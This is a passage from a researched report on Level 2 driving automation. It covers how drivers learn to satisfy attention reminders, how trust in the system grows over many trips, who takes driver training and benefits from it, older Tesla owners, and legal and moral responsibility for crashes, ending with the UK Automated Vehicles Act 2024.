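|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reminder only | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Reminder that escalated | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The drivers got more reminders over the weeks but let fewer of them escalate. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts in total. In the periods around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Drivers also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned how long they could do this without consequences.

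People can evidently learn a system's rules within weeks when it responds to every lapse in much the same way. But these drivers learned the rule that the car enforced, which was to nudge the wheel from time to time, and some did it with a knee. In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so even those holding it properly learned mainly that the car required a small tug.

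Neither trial tested whether distracted drivers missed hazards, and both ended after four weeks, so nobody knows whether attention would have declined further. Good initial instruction may not prevent this decline. In the Japanese study of five-minute briefings, drivers' trust grew with use whichever briefing they had received.

### How unused warnings fade

The drivers in the study by Beggiato and colleagues had all read the manual, so they started with good information about the cruise control's limitations. Over the ten drives, experience confirmed some of what they had read, but they tended to forget the limitations they never encountered.

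Drivers do encounter some limitations regularly. In *System limitation experiences by Swedish drivers using ACC and LKA*, Klingegård and Larsson surveyed 1,002 users of adaptive cruise control in 2021. Of these, 72% had had to turn it off even though they wanted to use it, most often because of dirty sensors (45%), complex traffic (43%) or bad weather (31%). Another 20% had never had to do this. The respondents had answered a Facebook advertisement and 85% were men, so they don't represent Swedish drivers in general.

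Cruise control will not switch on if its sensors are too dirty, so a driver can hardly miss the problem. After this has happened a few times, the driver may reasonably infer that the car can detect conditions it cannot handle. That belief is dangerous in roadworks, where the car may follow the wrong lines without warning. Still, only 17% of the cruise-control users said they were comfortable using it near roadworks, so many remain wary there.

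Frequent small errors might help drivers stay wary. Larsson cites an estimate by the engineer Hermann Winner that adaptive cruise control picks the wrong vehicle to follow about once an hour. Winner thought this could be an advantage, because drivers who regularly have to step in know that the system is fallible and are prepared to step in again. If he is right, drivers will be less prepared for the rare errors once the frequent ones, which are the easiest to find, have been fixed.

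### What 300 trips without a failure prove

The earlier example of rare errors can also be counted in trips instead of hours. If a system fails dangerously on one trip in 1,000, about 74% of drivers will see no failure in 300 trips (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). What should a driver who has seen no failure conclude about the next trip?

The answer depends on what the driver believed at the start. Suppose the driver had no idea how reliable the system was and considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n trips without a failure, the estimated chance of a failure on the next trip is then

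1/(n + 2)

For 300 trips, this is 1 in 302. The true risk is 1 in 1,000, so the driver has overestimated the danger by a factor of about three and seems to have a comfortable safety margin.

The margin comes from the starting assumption, not from the trips. Someone with a uniform prior expects the car to fail on half of all trips, and nobody who believed that would use it. A more trusting driver might start with an estimate of 1 in 10,000 and hold it as firmly as if it rested on about 10,000 earlier trips. After the same 300 trips, this driver's estimate would be about 1 in 10,300, a tenth of the true risk. The trips provide little evidence about which driver is closer to the truth. They would not rule out a much worse system, since about 5% of drivers would complete 300 trips without a failure in a car that failed once in 100 trips (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

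Even a correct estimate can mislead, because 1 in 1,000 sounds negligible. A driver who makes two trips a day will make about 7,300 in ten years and should expect about seven dangerous failures. The number also leaves out what a failure costs. Suppose that a driver would pay €5 to be able to read messages during a trip, that a driver who reads will miss any failure, that one missed failure in ten is fatal, and that the driver's life is worth €2 million. If the chance of a failure is p, the expected cost of reading is

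p × 0.1 × €2,000,000 = €200,000 × p

| Estimated risk of failure per trip | Expected cost of reading messages |
|---|---|
| 1 in 302 | €662 |
| 1 in 1,000 | €200 |
| 1 in 10,300 | €19 |
| 1 in 40,000 | €5 |

On these figures, even the trusting driver ought to keep watching. Reading is only worthwhile if the system fails less than once in 40,000 trips, and a driver would need about 120,000 trips without a failure to be 95% confident of that, which would take 164 years at two trips a day. Even a driver who valued the messages ten times as highly would need 16 years of flawless trips. No private driver can collect enough evidence to justify looking away. A manufacturer with a million cars on the road could collect enough in a day, provided that it recorded the failures its drivers caught as well as the crashes.

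Drivers also have to survive a failure to learn from it. If every dangerous failure killed the driver, no living driver would have experienced one, however bad the system was. Real failures are seldom that deadly, but drivers who have been lucky enough to avoid them are still more likely to recommend their cars to friends.

### When the car changes

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same for all 300 trips. At two trips a day, the trips would take five months, and a car that receives a software update every two months would go through two or three versions in that time. If the latest version has a new fault, only the trips since the update provide evidence about it.

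Updates at this rate are realistic. Mueller and colleagues list twelve versions of Tesla's software that ran on their cars during the study. In the IIHS trial, the dealer updated the Volvos twice without being asked and provided little documentation of the changes. A researcher who knew the cars found out what had changed by driving one. Before the first update, the automatic steering often switched off in curves, in tunnels and at exits without lane lines. Afterwards, it stayed on more continuously there.

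For most drivers this was an improvement, but someone who had learned to take the wheel at every exit would no longer have needed to and might have dropped the habit. The update also removed many of the small interruptions that reminded people the system had limits. Group C, which drove after both updates, used Pilot Assist the most and was the most distracted, as one would expect if Winner is right. But group B, which drove after the first update, used it no more than group A had. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said the team could not be sure the differences had anything to do with the software.

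Some of the Dutch examiners thought drivers had to learn by exposure because the software was a "black box" that nobody could explain. Drivers can learn about such a system through exposure to some extent. As Larsson notes, people once learned to work with a particular horse without understanding its brain. They needed only to know how it usually behaved. Drivers can likewise learn that their car brakes late behind motorcycles or wanders on worn markings, if it does so often enough for them to notice a pattern.

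The objection is stronger for rare failures. A driver who sees one strange error in a year can't tell whether the cause was the low sun, the colour of a lorry or something no person would notice, so doesn't know when to expect another. The objection also gets stronger as systems become more capable. Basic cruise control follows the vehicle ahead by fairly simple rules, which may be why drivers learned it in a few hours. Winner warned that if cruise control took more of the traffic situation into account, drivers would find it harder to understand when and why it acted. A car's behaviour, unlike a horse's, can also change overnight.

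### Letting drivers meet failures safely

One compromise between classes and unsupervised experience is to let drivers experience failures with an instructor, in a simulator or on a test track. Some evidence suggests that this improves understanding. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues exposed users and non-users of adaptive cruise control to a failure in a simulator. Their mental models became more accurate afterwards, but their trust in the system did not change. Trust also had no influence on how they drove with the system in this study, so it may be the wrong thing to measure.

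Practice with failures can also improve how drivers respond to them. Wu and colleagues cite the 3M programme ("mistakes, mentoring and mastery"), which improved drivers' take-over performance. They also cite a study in which short training was enough to keep even novices' take-over times within safe limits. These results concern Level 3. At Level 2, the benefit may be limited to the kinds of failure that drivers have practised, as it was in the control-room experiments.

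A sensible course would therefore include varied failures with long gaps between them. Drivers would need to repeat it as they forgot what they had learned, and the instructor would need to revise it whenever an update changed how the car fails. The course would cost far more than a video, but perhaps not much more than an ordinary driving lesson if a simulator were good enough.

Such a course is a better way to learn what a failure looks like than waiting for one on the road, but it is much less likely to succeed in keeping drivers watchful. A driver who spends one afternoon a year with an instructor will make about 700 other trips that year, and on nearly all of them the car will seem to manage well without supervision.

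## Who takes training and who benefits from it

Training changes how people drive only if they take it, learn from it and act on it at the wheel, and fewer people remain at each step. Suppose a carmaker offers a course to 1,000 owners. If 30% finish it, 60% of those learn the material, and half of those act on it while driving, the course changes how 90 owners drive (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5).

These rates are invented, but they show how a brilliant lesson could achieve less than a good way of getting people to attend.

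| Change to the example | Owners who act on the course |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Everyone who finishes learns the material | 150 |
| Everyone who learns the material acts on it | 180 |
| Everyone finishes | 300 |

The last figure is probably too optimistic, because people who have to be pushed to take a course may learn less from it than volunteers do. The figure of 90 may also overstate the course's effect. If 60 of those owners would have watched the road anyway, the course changed the behaviour of only 30.

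### Getting drivers to take a course

Most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction in partial automation, according to the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025). Dealers have little time to provide it. Zhang and colleagues in Michigan cite a 2015 report by the market researcher J.D. Power, in which buyers spent about an hour choosing a car, an hour negotiating, and half an hour each on paperwork and delivery.

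The AAA Foundation study looked at what would make drivers take up training without being told to. The researchers asked participants to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E, which they described as a prototype, on a 107-mile route using its partial automation. They made training materials available but did not instruct anyone to use them. Half the participants could watch a video on the car's screen while parked. The other half were invited at set points to play short interactive messages as they drove. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

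More than 80% of the drivers who received the interactive messages completed most or all of them, and most appeared to pay attention. Participants were significantly more likely to report using these messages than the video or the flip-book. How the training was offered may have mattered as much as its format, since drivers had to remember the video and stop the car to watch it.

Replacing the 30% in the example above with 80% would be a mistake, because these drivers were in an unfamiliar car, with cameras on them, and had set aside the day for a study. An owner on the way to work has less reason to accept a lesson. The researchers had also picked a route with light traffic and started the messages only on straight stretches where nobody was merging, which a carmaker would find hard to guarantee. Afterwards, 66% to 74% of participants, depending on the type of training, said they would use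 it if they found it in a rental car, but saying so takes no effort. The researchers did not test whether the training worked.

Before the road study, the researchers held four focus groups with owners of partially automated cars. The owners wanted training they could do at their own pace and rejected the idea of in-person demonstrations, for instance by dealership staff.

Courses with an instructor therefore tend to attract a particular kind of driver. Between September 2024 and March 2025, motoring clubs in Belgium, Germany, Slovenia and Spain taught a stand-alone course on driver assistance as part of Hi-Drive, a European research project. *Outcomes of the educational campaign and driver training* (Beckmann, Fesalbon and colleagues, 2025) reports on 172 trainees, including seven who took a simulator version at a German institute. The trainees had held a licence for almost 27 years on average,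 135 of them were men, and 57% already used driver assistance every day. They may still have had plenty to learn, but a course that relies on volunteers will miss many owners who have never thought about the subject.

The course lasted three and a half hours, longer than J.D. Power's buyers took to buy a car. One instructor thought individual training was too expensive to sell to private drivers. Some instructors suggested reaching drivers through employers that provide company cars, since an employer can send people on a course during working hours.

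### What the instructors noticed

For *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*, Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) interviewed 14 of the instructors who had taught the course. Seven worked in Slovenia, four in Germany, two in Spain and one in Belgium. All were men, and they had taught for an average of 14.5 years. The course consisted of half an hour of theory, 75 minutes on a track, 90 minutes on public roads and a short debriefing. It covered adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, as well as functions that need no monitoring, such as blind-spot warnings and emergency braking.

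All 14 instructors thought the course worked. Their view is some evidence that it did, because they had watched people struggle with the systems for hours, but they were judging their own teaching and did not see how anyone drove afterwards. They said some trainees did not know what their car could do, or were afraid of it, and left the systems off, while others relied on the systems too much. One trainee had told an instructor that in heavy traffic, with lane keeping and cruise control on, he could be on social media because the car was driving itself.

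The instructors found that older drivers had more trouble than younger ones. Many had never driven an automatic, and one instructor said that everything else in the car was "science fiction" to them. He remembered a man who had asked a service centre to switch off every assistance function. Another instructor thought the systems would be an extra burden for drivers already struggling with traffic and signs. The theory session also went into too much detail for some older trainees.

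Differences between cars made this worse. A trainee who learns to press a button in the club's Škoda may find the same function in a menu, under another name, in their own car. Several instructors therefore recommended teaching older people one to one and in their own cars. With other trainees, they liked having two or three to a car, because one person's question often helped the rest. Individual lessons would need two or three times as many instructor hours, and they resemble the kind of demonstration that the owners in the American focus groups did not want.

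One instructor disagreed that age was important and thought that anyone willing to learn could. Kim and colleagues report that the instructors saw no important difference between men and women. Beckmann and colleagues, who summarise the same 14 interviews, say that age and gender had some influence but that previous experience with the systems mattered more. Because the two accounts differ slightly on gender, neither is strong evidence about its effect.

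The instructors believed that the course taught new users the basics and corrected experienced users' misunderstandings. They wanted new drivers to wait, typically for about six months after starting to drive, because learning to drive is demanding enough. This advice is professional opinion, since none of them had taught the course to novices. An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the advice. In it, novices made less stable evasive manoeuvres than experienced drivers after taking over from automation. But if a new driver's first car has a Level 2 system, the driver will spend those six months learning to use it from the car itself, without training. A compromise would be to correct the worst misconceptions in the theory lessons and leave the practice until later.

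### What the trainees' answers showed

Questionnaires that the trainees filled in before and after the course only partly confirm the instructors' impressions. Beckmann and colleagues found that trainees answered significantly more knowledge questions correctly afterwards. Trainees also rated the systems as easier to use (4.03 on a five-point scale, up from 3.65) and were slightly more willing to use them (4.26, up from 4.13).

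Average trust was about the same before training (3.63) and after (3.60), although several instructors had described frightened trainees who came to trust the systems. It seems more likely that the instructors remembered the most striking cases than that wary people gained trust while overconfident people lost it, as they should in a good course. Such a shift would have made the trainees' answers more alike, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

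There was no untrained comparison group, and nobody measured how the trainees drove. The published results also do not report older and younger trainees separately. Comparing the countries would not isolate the effect of age, because trainees averaged 57 years of age in Slovenia and 34 in Belgium but also had different instructors and cars.

The greater willingness to use the systems is beneficial for some functions and less clearly so for others. An older driver who stops disabling emergency braking gains protection without taking on a new task. One who starts using cruise control and lane steering together has to monitor them, and the course may have persuaded some people to use these systems without making them good at monitoring.

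In the Michigan experiment, which compared a manual, an illustrated summary and simulator practice, older participants scored a little lower than middle-aged ones on the knowledge tests. The estimated gaps were 5 percentage points on true-or-false questions and 9 on multiple choice, and neither was statistically significant. The results are not strong evidence that older people fail to learn the facts, but with only 36 participants, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

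### Who takes over well

Most research on differences between drivers measures how well they take over, usually from a Level 3 system. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) gave 113 drivers, aged 20 to 60, an unusually hard test. They read a scrolling text for about six minutes while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, and the car issued a take-over request. Two faster cars were coming up in the next lane, and three seconds later the first was in the blind spot. The driver could move over between them, slow down and follow them, or brake to a stop.

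The participants also took tests of attention, memory and self-control. Three things predicted who would avoid a collision:

- spatial working memory, which the researchers measured with a standard test called the Corsi task
- coordination of hand and eye, tested by following a moving target
- the distance they drove each year

Working memory probably mattered because the driver had to remember where the other cars were while deciding what to do. Surprisingly, people with better inhibitory control, the ability to ignore distractions and hold back a response, were more likely to crash. The researchers suggest that these people had concentrated so hard on the reading that they were slow to adapt. If so, the finding might not apply at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be concentrating on the road and being able to ignore a buzzing phone could help.

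The best statistical model classified about 71% of the drivers correctly. In the earlier study that supplied the scenario, 59% of drivers crashed. If the proportion was similar here, the model was only about 12 percentage points more accurate than predicting a crash for every driver. A licensing authority that used such tests to decide who may use automation would misjudge about 29 drivers in every 100.

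Age is a weak guide to how drivers take over from automation. Wu and colleagues conclude that older people are generally slower to take over. *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, a simulator study of 76 drivers, also found that they take longer to respond and decide, but that 20 seconds was enough for drivers to take over. Shipman's *Older Adults No Slower Than Young Adults at Taking Control* describes an experiment at North Carolina State University in which older drivers were just as quick as younger ones, although they braked harder. Two meta-analyses that Schnebelen and colleagues discuss found that age accounts for only a small part of the variation between drivers.

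The driver's activity before a take-over request may explain some of the disagreement. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, note that older drivers often do worse after a request, especially if they were busy with something else. Findings on gender are contradictory, but those on experience are more consistent. In the studies that Schnebelen and colleagues review, experienced drivers take over better than novices, but no sooner.

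Muslim, Itoh and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance*, tried to study several of these factors together. Forty drivers in Japan used four versions of a simulated Level 3 system for traffic jams. Each time, the car came up behind slow traffic while the next lane was moving freely. One version only slowed down, one suggested that the driver take over and change lanes, one prompted the driver to approve a lane change, and one announced that it would change lanes in six seconds unless the driver objected.

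Average reaction times ranged from 4.7 to 10.8 seconds. The fastest group was older women who had used automated driving before and received the suggestion to take over, and the slowest was younger men new to automation whose car just slowed down. Muslim and colleagues conclude that combinations of factors matter more than any one of them. They may be right, but each combination of gender, age and practice contained only five people, and the significant differences between these groups form no clear pattern. Everyone in the "older" group was over 45 and had driven for more than 25 years, so the study cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of experience. No crash was imminent either, so a driver who waited ten seconds lost only a little time in a queue.

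"Practice" here meant having used automated driving in the previous three months. The researchers did not assign people to practise, so those who had practised may already have differed from the others, for instance by being keener on technology.

### Slower drivers and the benefit of training

It is tempting to conclude from such studies that the drivers who do worst need training most, or that training would be wasted on them. Neither follows. Suppose that untrained younger drivers catch 80% of an automated car's failures and untrained older drivers catch 50%. Here are two invented ways in which a course could turn out:

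| | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger drivers | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Older drivers, if the course suits them | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Older drivers, if it does not | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

A study of untrained drivers would find the same gap of 30 points in both cases. A study that trained everybody would still find older drivers behind, by 20 points or 38, and could not tell how much the course had contributed. To find out who benefits more, researchers need trained and untrained drivers of both ages, and they need to compare the two gains. Statisticians call the difference between the gains an interaction. If the course suits older drivers, it is

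(70 − 50) − (90 − 80) = 10 percentage points

Even then, "benefits more" can mean a larger drop in percentage points or a larger proportional drop. In this example, the course cuts the share of failures that older drivers miss from 50% to 30%, and the share that younger drivers miss from 20% to 10%. Older drivers gain twice as many percentage points, but younger drivers have the larger proportional drop (50%, compared with 40%). When places on the course are limited, percentage points are the more useful measure because they show how many misses each place prevents.

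Interactions are hard to detect because the uncertainty in all four groups adds up. A study in which each driver met one failure would need about 2,200 people, divided equally among the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting those 10 points at the usual significance level. The training studies described so far had between a few dozen and a few hundred participants.

The Michigan experiment comes closest to testing whether the benefit of training depends on age. It compared two age groups and three kinds of training, but it had no untrained group and only about six people in each combination. When Zhang and colleagues analysed how often people switched on lane keeping, they tested for interactions and dropped them because none was significant. With so few people, this is weak evidence that both ages benefited equally. They nevertheless conclude that short training can improve the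 use of these systems "particularly for senior drivers". They found that older drivers, whatever their training, left lane keeping on for about 36 seconds longer at a time than younger drivers, and adaptive cruise control for about 45 seconds longer. This is a difference between age groups, not an effect of training, and older drivers may have been more comfortable with the systems or slower to intervene.

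Other studies show that older people can use tailored instruction, but not that they gain more from it than younger people would. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which individual on-road lessons reduced older drivers' unsafe behaviour by about 26% compared with classroom teaching, but the study involved ordinary driving. In *A methodological framework for evaluating ADAS training for older drivers*, Pełka and Rodak (2026) tried out a simulator course for people over 50 with 25 participants, mainly to learn whether such a course was feasible and how people perceived it.

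The best evidence on how previous experience affects the benefit of training comes from DeGuzman's online study, in which only newcomers improved significantly. This suggests aiming courses at new owners, though the study had no untrained group for comparison.

### Older drivers and their Teslas

Joan Spalding is 89 and lives on a steep, winding road outside Denver. She had several minor accidents, then a serious one while turning left. Her son, who already had a Tesla, suggested she get one too. According to NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026), she now barely touches the wheel or pedals, and a photograph shows her praying with a rosary as the car drives. She says the car does safer things than she would.

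Nobody outside Tesla knows how many people are in her position. The company reports more than 1.7 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), 67% more than a year earlier, but does not say how many belong to older people. It does advertise to them. Osmonbekov reports that in July 2026 Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses the system to visit her family. *Elderly People Who Can't Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas* (Landymore, 2026) describes another video, which Tesla's North American account endorsed, featuring a 71-year-old who says "My eyes are getting bad".

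These drivers gain a great deal of mobility from the car, often because their eyesight, reactions or concentration have declined, but supervising a Level 2 system requires all three. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the same limits make such people "a poor backup for the software". White's clients give him a reason to take this view, but Alexandra Mueller, who led the month-long study of new Tesla drivers, also told NPR that older drivers might not be ready or able to take control in an emergency.

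Spalding's family could still be right that she is safer than before. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an older driver would crash once in 2,000 trips when driving by hand, and that the car makes one dangerous error in 1,000 trips. If she misses 40% of those errors, she will crash once in 2,500 trips, a modest improvement. A good supervisor who missed only 10% would crash once in 10,000 trips, a quarter as often.

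The answer changes if the car also changes how much she drives. If she makes twice as many trips, she will crash more often in a year, even though each trip is safer. And if she would otherwise have stopped driving, every crash is an extra one, which she and her family would have to weigh against her independence. There is no evidence yet on which of these cases is typical. Johnathon Ehsani of Johns Hopkins University said in a *Fast Company* report, quoted by Landymore, that "we know nothing" about how willing people are to adopt these cars and how they use them.

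A course might help some of these owners. Birsen Donmez, another researcher quoted in that report, says that older people do not know the systems' limitations, and the Michigan results suggest that they can learn them. But the older drivers the European instructors described were mostly wary and tended to switch features off, whereas Spalding trusts her car more than herself. The instructors usually succeed in persuading nervous drivers that the systems work, which would be the wrong lesson for her. She also blamed her left-turn crash on inattention, saying "I wasn't focusing on what I should be doing". If her lapses come from declining concentration, a lesson about the software's limits will not prevent them.

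Tesla is well placed to test whether training helps older drivers. The trial of new owners proposed earlier could include enough drivers over 70 to compare their gains with those of younger owners. Even 2,200 participants would be only about one for every 770 of Tesla's subscriptions.

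## Whether a driver who cannot monitor well should be held responsible

If Joan Spalding's Tesla ran a red light and hit someone, the law would treat her as the driver, even though she relies on the car partly because her attention has lapsed in the past. Stanton (2015), in *Driverless cars are a catch 22*, argued that carmakers ask the impossible when they take control away from drivers but leave them "with all the accountability". In Stanton's simulator studies, up to a third of people using automated vehicles failed to recover from emergencies.

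Companies have taken different positions on responsibility for crashes. When a Google self-driving car hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted part of the responsibility. After a fatal crash that May, Tesla stressed that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility", as *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* recounts. The cases differ, though, because Google was testing its own car and the Tesla belonged to a customer.

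### The argument from fairness

The case against blaming the driver alone runs like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for failing to do something only if they had a fair chance of doing it.
2. Most drivers cannot keep monitoring a reliable automated system for long.
3. So many drivers who miss a failure had no fair chance of catching it.
4. The companies that sell these systems know this, or should, and still rely on drivers to catch failures.
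5. So the blame for a missed failure should not rest on the driver alone.

A fair chance means more than a possibility. A lifeguard assigned to watch six pools might happen to be looking at the right one when a swimmer gets into trouble, but few people would blame the lifeguard for looking at another.

The claim that drivers cannot monitor is too strong. Most drivers on Volvo's test track avoided the obstacle when the car did not brake, though more than a quarter hit it. Whether such odds give drivers a fair chance is a moral judgement that more experiments would not settle.

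It also matters why a driver missed the failure. The argument for excusing a driver is strongest when the driver's mind wandered, because nobody decides to let that happen, and much weaker when the driver picked up a phone. A driver who watches the road but expects the car to steer around an obstacle falls in between, and whether it is fair to blame that driver depends on what the carmaker had led people to expect.

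This conclusion still allows the driver to be blamed in part, and it does not prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong in a particular case. If no one could have foreseen or caught the failure, there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

In practice, people often blame whoever was at the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the machinery that had confused them.

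The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the driver had chosen to look at a phone, and so may deserve some of the blame even if they took more than their share.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is a standard for when people can properly be held responsible for what an automated system does. It came from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

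Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, treat these reasons as expectations, so a car should obey the traffic rules if its driver expects it to. A car that follows old lane markings through roadworks fails the tracking condition on its own, because it is not responding to the driver's wish to get through safely. A Level 2 car and its driver can still meet the condition together if the driver corrects the car in time.

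Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suryana and colleagues add that if that person is to be the driver, the driver must be fully aware of the supervisory role and adequately trained for it.

| Condition | What a Level 2 driver must know | What the driver must be able to do |
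|---|---|---|
| Tracking | What the car should be doing at that moment | Notice that it is doing something else and correct it in time |
| Tracing | What the system cannot handle, and that catching its errors is the driver's job | Keep monitoring for as long as the system is on |

A driver can meet the requirements in the middle column and fail those in the right column. Someone who has read the manual and accepted the role may still lose concentration after 40 minutes, and accepting responsibility does nothing to prevent this.

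The person who satisfies the tracing condition need not be the driver. It could be a manager who knows how often people miss the system's failures and decides to sell it anyway. This makes the theory useful for considering whether people other than the driver are responsible. It is less useful for dividing blame among several people, because it sets conditions for a well-designed system but gives no formula for each person's share.

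### How much control drivers feel they have

Suryana and colleagues applied the two conditions to interviews, averaging 78 minutes, with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Tracking failed when the technology reached its limits, when the weather or the road was poor, and when the car performed adequately technically but did not satisfy the user. Tracing depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were, and which system they were using.

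These users probably knew more than most owners. The researchers found them through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly by their safety scores and warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". If even these drivers followed the instructions inconsistently, knowing their role is not enough to make people perform it. However, the interviews cannot show whether the drivers were unable to monitor or chose not to, and the interviewers had not set out to study meaningful human control.

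*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what drivers felt with what they did. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road at a fixed 50 km/h, with oncoming cars in the other lane. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

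The drivers tried two arrangements. In shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, each sensing the other's force. In traded control, the automation handed over control when the driver applied enough force and took it back after the driver eased off. After each drive, the drivers rated how much control they had and how responsible they felt, among other things.

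The more the driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt understood by the car. In their comments, drivers said that their sense of control fell when the car resisted their steering or pulled in a different direction, and rose when it gently guided them in the direction they intended.

Earlier research reviewed by George and colleagues found that as automation increases, people feel less that an action is their own, and that they then accept less responsibility for the outcome. A driver may therefore feel like a passenger while the law treats them as fully in charge. But a smooth, cooperative car could make people feel in control, and so responsible, without making them any better at catching its mistakes.

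The experiment did not test that, since each drive lasted under two minutes and the researchers had told participants the automation might cause collisions. The participants were also all aged between 23 and 36. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

### A duty to intervene

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked whether the law may require people to watch an automated car and then blame them when they fail to step in. They were writing about cars that drive at least as safely as an average person. They think drivers would have a moral duty to watch if such cars cut accidents by 15% and watching them cut deaths by another 15%. The duty would cover only dangers that drivers could reasonably have foreseen and reacted to in time.

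Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that people could monitor an automated car well enough to intervene. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If an automated car had one per 2 million kilometres, someone driving 15,000 kilometres a year would be watching for an event that happens, on average, once in 133 years. They argue that if drivers typically cannot intervene, blaming them is a form of defamation, because the state would be telling the public that a person's inattention had killed someone when that person never had a real chance to prevent the death.

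Level 2 cars make errors far more often than the cars Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had in mind, and their drivers prevent crashes. On Volvo's test track, nearly all the drivers would have hit the obstacle if they had not been watching. A general duty to monitor is therefore easier to defend at Level 2. It can still be wrong to blame a particular driver for breaching it, because a rule that prevents many crashes overall may be too hard for someone to follow in the three seconds that matter.

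### The decision to switch the system on

The most direct reply to the argument from fairness is that nobody has to use these systems. Courts blame drivers who fall asleep at the wheel for having carried on while tired, even though a sleeping driver cannot steer. Someone who monitors badly could similarly be at fault for choosing to switch the system on.

This reply works only if the driver knew, or should have known, that they would monitor badly. Tired people usually notice that they are tired, but a new owner has little reason to expect to monitor badly, and months of uneventful driving will make it seem that they monitor well. The reply is much stronger against someone whose car has repeatedly warned them for not paying attention. It also applies to the manufacturer, which chose to sell a product that depends on monitoring and knew far more than the driver about how people use it.

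Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider a related view, that anyone who uses a car accepts the risk of harming others and should answer for the harm. They accept the premise, but point out that every user takes much the same risk. If a thousand drivers look at their phones for five seconds and one of them kills a child, the others did the same thing but were lucky. Philosophers call it moral luck when chance affects how much blame a person deserves. Thomas Nagel thought chance could affect a driver's blame, provided the driver had already done something wrong.

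Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that driving always puts other people at some risk, so no driver is entirely without fault. On Nagel's view, then, even the most careful driver could deserve heavy blame for an unlucky accident, which they think is absurd. Their objection suggests that the thousand drivers deserve more equal treatment, for instance through penalties for looking away whether or not anyone gets hurt, but it does not excuse looking at a phone.

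### Compensation without blame

An injured pedestrian needs money for treatment whether or not the driver deserves blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that users of automated cars share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. If a million cars caused 100 crashes a year at €500,000 each, every owner would pay €50 a year. Victims would not have to prove who had been inattentive, and nobody would have to blame an unlucky driver for a death.

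If only users paid, manufacturers would have less reason to make their cars safer. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would therefore keep manufacturers partly liable, especially those that knowingly sell a car with a serious defect, but not so liable that they stop developing a technology that saves lives.

If drivers no longer risked blame, they might also choose distractions such as texting more often, which is a good reason to keep some responsibility on them. The risk of blame is less likely to stop their thoughts from wandering, because drivers already have their own lives at stake, and in laboratory studies of vigilance, rewards helped only briefly. If drivers and manufacturers shared responsibility, drivers would still have a reason to put their phones away, and manufacturers would have a reason to detect phone use.

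### Where British law draws the line

In most countries, the person using a Level 2 system is legally the driver and can face prosecution as if they had been steering by hand. In their joint report *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission accepted that people find passive monitoring hard. They recommended a sharp legal boundary. Either a person must monitor the car and is its driver, or the car drives itself and the person should not face prosecution for how it drives.

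Parliament adopted this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. When an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge", with immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives. The immunity ends if the user does not take control within the time allowed after a take-over request. Users remain responsible for other things, such as insurance. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

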